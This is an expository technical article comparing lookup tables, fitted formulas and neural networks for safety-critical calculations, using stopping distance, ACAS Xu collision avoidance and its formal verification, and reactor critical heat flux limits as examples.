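Suppose the vehicle can estimate the available deceleration, which ranges from 3 to 8 m/s². A table with steps of 0.1 m/s² covers 51 decelerations, and with 17 speeds it has 867 entries. The program interpolates first between neighbouring decelerations and then between neighbouring speeds.

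The second derivative with respect to *a* is *v*²/*a*³, which is largest at 80 m/s and 3 m/s², where it is 237. Interpolating between decelerations therefore adds an error of at most (0.1²/8) · 237, or 0.30 m. Interpolating between speeds takes a weighted average of these values, which cannot increase that error. The two bounds add up to 1.34 m. The actual largest error is about 1.29 m, near 77.5 m/s and 3.05 m/s². Because the distance is convex in each input separately, the larger table also never underestimates it.

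A step of 0.5 m/s² would need only 187 entries, but the bound would rise to 8.4 m. A better second input is 1/*a*. At any fixed speed, the distance is linear in 1/*a*, so two columns are enough, one for 1/8 and one for 1/3. The table shrinks to 34 entries and the bound returns to 1.04 m, but each lookup needs one division.

### Least squares

If engineers know the form of the relation but not its constants, they can fit *b*·*v* + *c*·*v*² to the 17 distances. The method of least squares picks the *b* and *c* with the smallest average squared error, the same loss as in the heater example. Setting its derivatives with respect to *b* and *c* to zero gives two linear equations in the speeds *vᵢ* and distances *dᵢ*, which a computer solves directly:

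*b*·Σ*vᵢ*² + *c*·Σ*vᵢ*³ = Σ*vᵢdᵢ*

*b*·Σ*vᵢ*³ + *c*·Σ*vᵢ*⁴ = Σ*vᵢ*²*dᵢ*

Clean data gives *b* = 1 and *c* = 1/6, so the fit is exact at every speed, including speeds outside the table. Two distances at different speeds above zero would have been enough to find both values.

Now suppose the distances are measured, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 m. The fit still gives the reaction time to within about 0.04 s and the deceleration to within about 0.01 m/s². The fitted curve is typically wrong by 0.7 m at 40 m/s and by 1.3 m at 80 m/s. A table filled with the same measurements would do worse, because each entry would keep its own error of typically 2 m.

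But the fitted curve is as likely to be too low as too high. Engineers could add a margin of three standard errors, which is 3.8 m at 80 m/s. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, about one fit in 740 would still underestimate the distance at that speed. So with noisy data, engineers get a probability instead of an error bound, and even that probability assumes the formula has the right form. If the brakes fade at high speed, no values of *b* and *c* can represent the fade, and more data of the same kind won't remove the error.

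A least-squares fit gets its constants from data, but engineers can check them. For example, they know that *b* is a reaction time, so they would reject a fit that made it negative.

### The table as a neural network

A common building block of neural networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one layer of 15 such units can reproduce the speed table exactly:

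(11/6)·*v* + (5/3)·[max(0, *v* − 5) + max(0, *v* − 10) + … + max(0, *v* − 75)]

The first term gives the slope of the first straight piece. At 5 m/s the first unit switches on and increases the slope by 5/3, at 10 m/s the second unit does the same, and so on until there are 16 pieces. From 0 to 80 m/s, this network gives the same distances as the table, with the same bound.

The network can't do better by having more pieces, since a one-layer network has at most one breakpoint per unit, as *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) notes. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proves that a curve with *p* straight pieces needs at least *p* − 1 units and never more than *p*. Here 15 units are enough only because the separate term (11/6)·*v* supplies the slope of the first piece. Without that term, the network needs a sixteenth unit. Extra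 layers can produce many more pieces from the same number of units, but the slopes of those pieces then depend on one another.

A network could also halve the largest error, to 0.52 m, but its estimate would then sometimes be too short. Engineers could get the same result, with the same drawback, by subtracting 0.52 m from every table entry.

So far, the weights came straight from the table. *Deep neural network approximation theory for high-dimensional functions* (2021) gives a general method for this. In practice, a training algorithm has to find the weights, and it usually doesn't find the best ones. *Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2022) found that straight-line interpolation was more accurate than trained ReLU networks with the same data and number of parameters, for functions of one or two inputs. With one input, the networks could have represented the interpolated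 curve, so the whole difference came from imperfect training.

A trained network's largest error can also be much larger than its average error. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022), a network trained on 1,000 points of a wavy curve had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, nearly 70 times the average.

For a trained 15-unit network, engineers can recover an error bound by checking each piece:

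1. They calculate the speed at which each unit switches on or off and sort these speeds. Together with 0 and 80 m/s, they mark the ends of at most 16 pieces.
2. On each piece the network is a straight line *α*·*v* + *β*, so its error is *α*·*v* + *β* − *v* − *v*²/6.
3. This error bends downwards. The worst underestimate is therefore at one end of the piece. The worst overestimate is at *v* = 3(*α* − 1) if that speed lies on the piece, and otherwise at an end.

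At most 33 evaluations give the exact largest error in each direction. The check is easy, but it uses the formula that the network was supposed to replace, and retraining the network means repeating the check. The table's error bound was known before any entries were filled in.

### Where the table stops working

The table becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 17 levels each, six inputs need 17⁶ entries, or about 24 million. At four bytes per entry that is 97 megabytes, which may already be too much for a small processor. Ten inputs need about two trillion entries, or 8 terabytes, and every entry has to be calculated. A small greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, the number of entries needed to cover every possible image has more than 24,000 digits.

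Improving accuracy also takes more entries as the number of inputs grows. The error of straight-line interpolation shrinks roughly as *N*^(−2/*n*), where *N* is the number of entries and *n* the number of inputs. To make the error 100 times smaller, a table with one input needs ten times as many entries, and a table with six inputs needs a million times as many.

Networks can sometimes avoid this growth. Michaud and colleagues found that networks often beat interpolation on formulas with more inputs, apparently because such formulas break down into small steps. For example, the product of three numbers is two multiplications of two numbers each. Networks with this structure built in performed slightly better still, which supports the explanation. So a network has an advantage when a function has many inputs and a simple inner structure. Engineers who know that structure can use it themselves,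 as they did with 1/*a*.

A smaller average error still does not guarantee a small error for every input. Berner and colleagues studied the case where engineers know only that the true function is some ReLU network of a given size. They proved that, whatever the training algorithm, the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error everywhere grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers. For one case with 15 inputs and seven layers, it exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A small average error needs far fewer samples. The result does not apply when engineers know more about the function, such as a limit on its curvature. The methods between a table and a network all rely on such knowledge.

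### Between a table and a network

*Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (Xu and Saleh, 2020) lists regression methods from straight lines and polynomials to random forests, Gaussian processes and deep networks. For a safety-critical function, sorting methods by what they guarantee is more useful.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated table | Error bound; no underestimates if the function is convex in each input | Limited second derivatives |
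| Cubic spline | Error bound that shrinks faster with the step | Limited fourth derivative |
| Sparse grid | Error bound with far fewer entries | Limited mixed derivatives |
| Monotone model | Never below the true value, if built for this | The output only rises, or only falls, with each input |
| Least squares | Exact on clean data; a probability on noisy data | The chosen form is right |
| Gaussian process | A probability | The chosen description of the function's smoothness is right |
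| Symbolic regression | None, but engineers can analyse the formula | Depends on the analysis |
| Trained network | None, until someone checks it | Depends on the check |

**Splines** join the entries with curves instead of straight lines. With cubic curves, halving the step typically divides the error by 16. A cubic spline with the right slopes at both ends would reproduce the stopping-distance formula exactly. For other functions, the spline may run slightly below the true curve, so engineers lose the guarantee against underestimates and must add the error bound as a margin.

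**Sparse grids** keep only the few combinations of inputs that contribute most to accuracy. With up to 17 levels per input, a standard sparse grid needs about 50,000 entries for six inputs instead of 24 million, and about 11 million for ten inputs instead of two trillion. The error is somewhat larger than on the full grid. The method works well only if the function doesn't change sharply when several inputs change together, and it can also underestimate a convex function.

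A table's interpolation method also matters. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) cites a comparison of two methods on a 9 × 9 × 9 table for correcting the colours of a monitor. One method's average error was 1 per cent larger than the other's, but its maximum error was only 60 per cent as large. Engineers would choose that method for a safety-critical function.

**Monotone models** require less prior knowledge. Engineers may know that stopping distance always rises with speed even when they know nothing about the curvature. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) used this property to build neural networks that never underestimate, and named braking distance as a possible use. They divide the input range into boxes and train the network so that its output at the lowest corner of each box is at least the true value at the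 highest corner. The network's weights are never negative, so its output can only rise with each input. Its output anywhere in a box is therefore at least its output at the lowest corner, which is at least the largest true value in the box.

The estimate is cruder if engineers know only that stopping distance increases with speed. For the interval from 20 to 25 m/s, the network would have to give at least 129.17 m, the true distance at 25 m/s, even at 20 m/s, where the true distance is 86.67 m. To guarantee an error near 1.04 m with this knowledge alone, engineers would need about 1,100 speed intervals, compared with 16 straight pieces in the table.

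Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs and 150,000 calculated examples. An ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3 but overestimated in only 65 per cent of the tests. The guaranteed network overestimated in all of them, but its typical error was 309. Adding 300 to an ordinary network's target values gave a similar error and no underestimates in the tests, but no proof covering the inputs between those tested. The team considered the guaranteed network accurate enough for this use, where an overestimate only means the aircraft takes a certain action less often. That network needed 17,088 stored numbers, about a ninth of the number of examples.

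**Gaussian processes** treat the unknown function as a random draw from a family of functions whose smoothness the engineers choose. For each input, the method returns an estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near the data and grows further away. Xu and Saleh consider this measure of uncertainty a distinctive advantage. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, objects that the method relies on restrictive assumptions and offers only probabilistic guarantees. Both points are right. The standard deviation helps engineers decide where to run the next simulation, but it should not replace an error bound, because it can be far too small if the true function is less smooth than they assumed.

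### Searching for the formula

Least squares finds the coefficients of a formula whose form engineers choose in advance, such as *b*·*v* + *c*·*v*². Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. A typical program keeps a population of formulas, scores them by accuracy and simplicity, and combines parts of the best ones into new candidates. For stopping distance it might return *v* + *v*²/6, which engineers could review and program like any other formula.

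The search quickly gets hard as formulas get longer. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* that even when the structure of the longest formula in a common physics benchmark is known, there are about 10³² ways to fill it in. In *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), the best of five tools, PySR, recovered 29 per cent of a secret set of 1,000 formulas, and three of the others recovered none. PySR recovered nearly all known physics formulas with one to three operations, the range that includes *v* + *v*²/6, but almost none with more than 13.

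Two months later, Ibata and colleagues reported that their method was the first to recover all 120 formulas in the physics benchmark exactly from noise-free data. It trains a neural network on the data and uses the network's derivatives to test whether the problem splits into smaller ones, for example into a sum of two functions with separate inputs. The final result is a formula, so if engineers used such a method, the learning would happen during design and only conventional code would go into the vehicle.

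A close fit doesn't prove that the formula is right. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) tested PySR and a newer tool on 12 formulas. Both matched the data equally often, but PySR found the exact formula in 8 per cent of cases and the newer tool in 75 per cent. Noise makes the exact formula harder to find. *Func-JEPA* (2026) reports that a new method found 62 per cent of formulas exactly at the highest noise level, while no other method exceeded 6 per cent, because the constants in their formulas had adapted to the noise. The new method's typical mistake at that level was to replace one constant with a wrong fraction. If 1/6 became 4/25 in the stopping-distance formula, the formula would look just as tidy, but the distance it gave at 80 m/s would be 43 m too short.

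Engineers don't need the exact formula for stopping distance inside the operating domain if they can bound the error of the one they have. This is easier with a short formula than with a neural network, because engineers can take the formula's derivatives by hand and see where it rises and bends.

### Inputs outside the range

At 100 m/s the true stopping distance is 1,766.7 m. Extending the table's last straight piece gives 1,683.3 m, which is 83 m too short. Repeating the last entry instead gives a distance 620 m too short. The guarantee against underestimates holds only between entries, and beyond the last one the error changes sign. The network that reproduces the table has the same 83 m error because its last piece also continues in a straight line.

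The least-squares fit does much better because it has the right form. Even with the noisy data, its typical error at 100 m/s is only 2.7 m. But a polynomial with the wrong form can be very inaccurate. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted one to a cooling object's temperature over the first 35 minutes. It was accurate for that period but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room.

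A conventional program can avoid the problem by checking that the speed is in range before it uses the table. If it accepts a speed only when `0 <= v <= 80` is true, it also rejects a "not a number" reading, since comparisons with such a value are false in most programming languages. The specification then has to define what happens after a rejection, for example that the vehicle slows down.

Replacing an out-of-range input with the nearest permitted value is safe only if it doesn't shorten the estimated stopping distance. Treating a deceleration of 9 m/s² as 8 m/s² is safe because it lengthens the estimate, but treating 2.5 m/s² as 3 m/s² makes the estimate 213 m too short at 80 m/s.

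The same range check can protect a network, but training data may also have gaps inside the range. For example, data that covers dry roads at all speeds but wet roads only at low speeds includes every speed and every deceleration, but no wet roads at high speed. A full table has an entry for that combination, but for a network, engineers need some measure of how far an input is from the training data.

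### When a small network can have a proved bound

Proving an error bound for a network is easiest when the network is a surrogate model, and Bemporad's method is designed for this case. It trains a small network to minimise its largest error instead of its average error. It then searches for the input where the network's error is largest, adds that input to the training data, and repeats the process. For a smooth bump-shaped function of two inputs, the method took under two minutes on a laptop with 100 initial points and 50 added ones.

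The largest error that the search finds is a true bound only if the search didn't miss a larger one. To rule this out, engineers need a limit on how fast the function and the network can change, called a Lipschitz constant. The stopping distance rises by at most 27.7 m for each extra 1 m/s, and a network that follows it closely has about the same limit, so the error can change by at most about 55 m per m/s. If engineers check the error at about 22,000 evenly spaced speeds, the error at any other speed can be at most 0.1 m larger than at the nearest checked speed. A grid this fine is easy to check for one input but impractical for six. Bemporad proves that a suitable search gets as close to the largest error as desired if it runs long enough, but he doesn't prove how long that takes. His experiments stop after at most 2,000 evaluations, so the bounds he reports come from a good search and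 still need a separate proof.

If engineers have only samples and can't ask for more, they have to assume a limit on how fast the true function changes. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) uses such a limit, a Lipschitz constant, to calculate an error bound that depends on the distance from the data. Such a limit is much harder to justify for reactor measurements or patient records, which also contain noise.

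The network also has to be small. Checking every piece works for 15 units and one input, but the number of pieces grows quickly with more inputs and layers. For units with curved outputs, *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces the curves with straight pieces and keeps the total change in the network's output below a chosen limit. Engineers can add that limit to the error they find for the simplified version. Formal verification can prove properties of some small networks, including ones for aircraft collision avoidance, but Christensen and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes formal verification as impractical beyond a few thousand units.

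A network with a proved bound is therefore worth considering when a function has perhaps three to six inputs, its exact calculation is too slow, and its lookup table is too large for the processor. The proof must cover the network as it runs on that processor, including rounding. For stopping distance, a runtime guard would need a trustworthy distance to check the network's output against, and the one-line formula already provides it.

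## Aircraft collision avoidance: a complete table replaced by a neural network

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, depends on a lookup table that is too large for many certified aircraft computers. Its developers calculated the table in advance, so they know the right output for 120 million situations. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Other teams have tried to prove that the networks are safe.

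### The rules that ACAS X replaces

Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Congress required such a system after two collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, killed 226 people.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the hand-written logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The program extends both aircraft's flight paths in straight lines to estimate the time until they are closest and the distance between them at that point. If both the time and the distance are small, it issues an advisory. To choose the advisory, it simulates a climb and a descent, each with a 5-second delay for the pilot's reaction followed by an acceleration of 0.25 g, and picks the direction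 that gives more separation. It then picks the lowest vertical speed that gives enough separation. Programmers added many more rules to handle sensor errors, differences between pilots, changes of direction and several intruders at once.

In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic did not do this. Developers later added a rule for this situation, but changing the logic is slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

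TCAS had no learned components, so its problems came from its large set of interacting rules. ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, replaces the rules with a table. Its developers calculate the table from an explicit model of how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, rather than training it on examples of good advice.

### Calculating the table

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions with uncertain results. Each state combines the aircraft's positions and speeds, and the possible actions are the advisories, including no advisory. For every state and action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state. It also includes penalties, which are high for a near mid-air collision and low for an advisory, with an extra penalty for reversing an advisory.

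Dynamic programming then finds the advisory with the lowest expected total cost in each state. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total cost of advisory *a* in state *s*, and *c*(*s*, *a*) is its immediate cost. The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′, each weighted by its probability *P*, and the minimum is over the next advisory *a*′.

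Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 10. In some state one second before the aircraft would meet, the probability of a collision is 0.05 if the aircraft does nothing and 0.01 if it turns. Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.05 · 1,000 = 50, while turning has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.01 · 1,000 = 20, so turning is better. The program uses this 20 as the penalty of the state when it calculates the states one second earlier. If an advisory had a penalty of more than 40, doing nothing would be better.

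This method takes every possible sequence of moves into account without listing them. For an early version with up to 10 million states, Kochenderfer and colleagues computed the table in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer, and it took up about 300 MB.

In flight, the computer estimates the aircraft's state once a second. Sensors are imprecise, so it keeps several possible states and gives each a weight. It looks up the penalty for every advisory in each state, calculates each advisory's weighted average, and issues the advisory with the lowest one. To change the advice, developers calculate a new table and upload it without changing the code.

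People still decide how the system should behave, by setting numerical penalties. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjustment over 15 months for the airliner version. The first three tables produced fewer alerts than TCAS but more disruptive climbs and descents. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added one that grows with the change in vertical speed an advisory requires. In simulations, the last version's collision risk was 59 per cent lower than that of TCAS, and it issued 28 per cent fewer disruptive alerts.

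The table's advice still caused some near mid-air collisions that would not have happened without it. These amounted to about 0.8 per cent of the near mid-air collisions that would occur with no system on board, compared with 1.6 per cent for TCAS. The table completely specifies the advice, but the advice is only as good as the model and cost function used to compute it.

### A table that doesn't fit

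The ACAS Xu table that researchers compressed gives horizontal advice. Its seven inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five outputs are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second.

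According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), dynamic programming produced a table with hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The developers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores change smoothly, a conventional method that had little effect on the advice. The remaining 120 million states have five scores each, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes per score.

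Modern hardware can easily store the 2.4 GB table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Older avionics computers would need a version smaller than about 120 MB, so the aim was to make the table about 20 times smaller while keeping the advice the same.

### Folding the table or training a network

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues compared a conventional compression method with a neural network. They called the conventional method origami because it folds the table. It splits the scores into 25 smaller tables, one for each pair of previous and current advisories, and subtracts an offset from each table. When the resulting tables are nearly identical or mirror images, the method stores only one of them. Engineers choose how much difference to tolerate.

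| Version | Size | States where the best advisory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Folded, strictest tolerance | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| Folded, second strictest | 492.6 MB | 0.36% |
| Folded, second loosest | 446.9 MB | 5.98% |
| Folded, loosest tolerance | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% |

Folding would be the better choice on a computer with 500 MB to spare, because it changes the best advisory in far fewer states than the network does, and a lookup takes only about 30 per cent longer than in the original table. But even the loosest folded version is larger than 120 MB. Decision trees of up to 100 MB, also tested in the 2018 paper, changed the best advisory in more than 6 per cent of states. Of the versions tested, only the network was both small enough and reasonably accurate.

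Julian and colleagues first trained the network, which had about 600,000 parameters, to minimise the average squared error. It estimated the scores accurately, but the best two advisories often have almost equal scores, so a small error can swap them. Where the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. They then changed the loss to penalise errors more heavily when those errors could change which advisory ranked first. This raised the agreement to between 90 and 94 per cent.

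The single large network was about 50 times slower than the table, which matters because the computer must handle up to 30 intruders every second. The team replaced the large network with 45 small ones of about 11,000 parameters each, one for each combination of nine vertical times and five previous advisories. Only one small network runs for each state, so this design is as fast as the table.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the large network had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.27 per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table it imitated. Julian and colleagues attribute this to how each handles states between grid points. The table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, so its advice changes abruptly, while the network's scores change continuously. Smoother interpolation might have given the table some of the same benefit.

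The 45 small networks at first did worse than an updated table, with a rate of 1.85 per 10,000 in 10 million encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. One cause was the table's penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course for a close pass. The penalty starts abruptly, and the networks reproduced it badly. The team removed it from the training data and used ordinary code to calculate it and add it to the networks' output. After this and one more change to the training, the rate fell to 1.45, slightly better than the table's, although the networks reversed their advice somewhat more often.

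These rates are averages over simulated encounters. A network that changes the best advisory in 2.07 per cent of 120 million states changes about 2.5 million advisories, and the simulations do not show whether any of those changes is dangerous.

### Reluplex: proofs about 45 networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues developed a formal verification method for neural networks that also covers the inputs between the grid points. They tested it on an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU units each. One property they checked was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead in certain situations.

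If engineers knew which units were on and which were off, the network would be a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm called simplex could look for an input that violates the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids trying most of them:

1. It writes the network's weighted sums, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the property as linear equations and inequalities. Each unit has one variable for the value going in and another for the value coming out.
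2. Simplex looks for values that satisfy all of these. At this stage, a unit's output may differ from max(0, input).
3. Reluplex corrects such units one at a time and lets simplex continue.
4. If it has corrected the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and another with it off.
5. If it finds values that satisfy everything, they describe an input that violates the property. If every case leads to a contradiction, no such input exists and the property holds.

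After splitting on about a tenth of the units, Reluplex could often settle all the others without further splits.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a violation in 36, and ran out of time in five. The longest successful check of a single network took about 50 hours.

Of the 36 violations, 35 concerned a single property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The team later judged these acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The remaining violation was a real mistake. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should have output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where it output neither,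 and its output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

The proofs have a technical gap, because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers and Katz and colleagues do not guarantee that rounding never affects a result. A larger limitation is that the ten properties specify only part of how the network should behave. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extended the method to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

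### Whole encounters

Even if a property holds for every single output, that does not prove that two aircraft stay apart, because the drone turns, and the computer reassesses the situation a second later and may change its advisory. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, an approach called closed-loop verification. They assumed easy conditions for the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed.

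The researchers worked backwards from all the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (152 m) apart. They divided these into about 1.27 million small sets of states. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks there. If the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, the researchers went back another second. If they could trace an encounter back to a point where the intruder was outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (18.5 km), the system had handled that encounter from the start and failed to resolve it.

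Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that the number of network runs would be finite. When they found a failure, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding to confirm it. They usually found a confirmed failure in less than a minute.

In one encounter, the drone was slow and the intruder fast. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone did not have enough time to get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back, causing a near mid-air collision. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but the networks receive them as numbers at opposite ends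 of a range.

Bak and Tran did not test the original table in these encounters, so their results don't show how many failures come from the compression. A table with the same range could also fail in the first encounter. The failure in the third looks more like a fault of the networks.

Random tests would have missed most of these problems. Bak and Tran repeatedly simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in earlier evaluations. A batch contained 17 failures on average when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. At that rate, testers would need about 21 million encounters to expect a single failure.

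Bak and Tran also used the method to prove that the version with rounded inputs is safe under some conditions. With the drone at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185 (about 220 and 200 km/h), they proved in about a minute that no encounter ends in a near mid-air collision. They also proved this for all intruder speeds when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), but that is faster than an airliner. At 964 feet per second, they found another failure.

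*Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* argues that such networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless they are exhaustively verified to be safe. By that standard, the early networks could not replace the table on their own.

### Keeping part of the table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues proposed using the network only where they could prove it agrees with the table. They treated the table as the requirement because aviation authorities had already recognised it through the standard, and they considered the ten Reluplex properties insufficient for certification.

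The check divides the range of inputs into boxes with table entries at the corners. The network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there matches the table's advisory at one or more corners. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at all corners, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. In a box that spans a boundary between two advisories, the network may give either.

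DeepPoly, a fast tool, checked the boxes first, taking about 15 minutes per network design. It overestimates the range of possible outputs, so it can prove agreement but can't show that the network is wrong. Reluplex and a similar tool then took 48 to 63 hours to check the remaining boxes. Wherever the network failed, the team kept the table entries. In flight, a conventional component acts as a runtime guard by checking which box the aircraft is in and using either the network or the stored entries. The extra data took up less than 1 MB for every design tested. In a presentation on the project, Pagetti (2023) reports that using networks reduced the overall storage needed from 4 GB to 3 MB.

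Damour and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the whole table. They needed no held-out test set because the table contains every case the network has to reproduce, which also makes memorising it an advantage.

The proof covers only aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which Damour and colleagues regard as the worst case most of the time. This case takes 304,000 boxes, while the full range of speeds and distances would take about 37 billion. The failures Bak and Tran found depended strongly on speed, so the other speeds need their own proof. The hybrid also inherits any mistake in the table, because the proof shows only that the hybrid agrees with the table, not that the aircraft avoid each other.

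Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have continued to work on hybrids. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) still describes the ACAS X data as difficult to store on certified hardware. It points out that a network alone loses information, but that storing part of the table alongside the network can save memory and keep the data correct. Christensen and colleagues did this by storing the entries their networks failed to reproduce in a lookup table.

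### Memory or machine learning

The published standard for ACAS Xu uses tables. RTCA and EUROCAE, the US and European organisations that write standards for aviation equipment, issued it jointly in December 2020. The second volume of EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020) describes the algorithms in 764 pages. Its scope refers to optimised lookup tables and does not mention neural networks. One module detects and tracks nearby aircraft, and another identifies threats and gives advice, with separate parts for climbs and descents and for turns. Manufacturers may choose the programming language and hardware, but their systems must produce the intended output. If the description conflicts with the algorithm, the algorithm is correct.

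*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation for the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, lists ACAS Xu among applications where machine learning is "not necessary" but saves memory or computing time. A manufacturer can avoid the network by certifying a computer with more memory, and can compare the known cost of doing so with the cost of verifying a network.

The network approximates the table, so engineers can compare the two in all 120 million states. This takes 20 hours at 0.6 milliseconds per state, the time Julian and colleagues measured for their large network. But real aircraft are nearly always between grid points, where the table has no entries to compare against and the network's output may vary.

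Rounding could remove this difficulty. If the aircraft's computer rounded every state to the nearest grid point before running the network, the network would receive only the 120 million checked states. Bak and Tran also suggest that rounding could help with certification, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table. The computer could store the correct scores for the 2.5 million states where the network's best advisory differs from the original table's. Each state would need 24 bytes, four to identify it and 20 for its five scores, so the corrections would take up about 60 MB, which is within the 120 MB limit.

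The advice could still sometimes differ from the table's, because the computer averages scores over several possible states, and small errors in those scores could change which advisory ranks first. Rounding would also remove the smooth changes between grid points. Julian and colleagues believe those smooth changes made the network safer than the table in simulations.

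## Reactor cooling limits: measured data, a standard table and learned models compared

The ACAS Xu networks could at best match their table, because the table defined the right answer. Nuclear engineers also have a standard table, which gives the heat load at which boiling water stops cooling a surface properly. But its values come from experiments, and for water-cooled tubes they are off by about 20 per cent on average. A network trained on the same experiments can therefore be more accurate than the table.

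### The limit and the margin

Water cools a fuel rod very effectively while it boils in small bubbles on the surface. The heat flux is the heat that leaves each square metre of the rod per second. If it reaches a value called the critical heat flux, steam keeps the water off the metal. In a pressurised water reactor, where the coolant is mostly liquid, a layer of steam forms along the rod. In a boiling water reactor, the rod may have only a thin film of water on it, which dries out. In both cases the fuel keeps producing heat, so the rod gets hotter and its metal casing may fail.

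Engineers express the safety margin as a ratio. For pressurised water reactors, they divide the predicted critical heat flux at a point on a rod by the actual heat flux there, and look for the lowest ratio in the core. If the prediction is 1,500 kW/m² and the actual heat flux is 1,000 kW/m², the ratio is 1.5. The lowest ratio has to stay far enough above 1 to allow for predictions that are too high. If predictions could be up to 25 per cent too high, the lowest permitted ratio would be 1.25. In the United States, the usual criterion is a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the hottest rod stays below its critical heat flux.

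A prediction that is too low is safe, but it makes the operator run the reactor at lower power than they need to. The critical heat flux limits the output of many reactors, which is one reason the industry wants better predictions.

### How the table came about

No theory predicts the critical heat flux under all conditions. *Critical Heat Flux Data Used to Generate the 2006 Groeneveld Lookup Tables* (2019), which the table's lead developer wrote for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that engineers have published more than 500 formulas, called correlations, for water-cooled tubes alone. Most correlations use the right inputs, but the way the inputs combine changes with the pattern of flow. Engineers also have more than 50 physics-based models, but these tend to be less accurate than a correlation within the range of that correlation's data.

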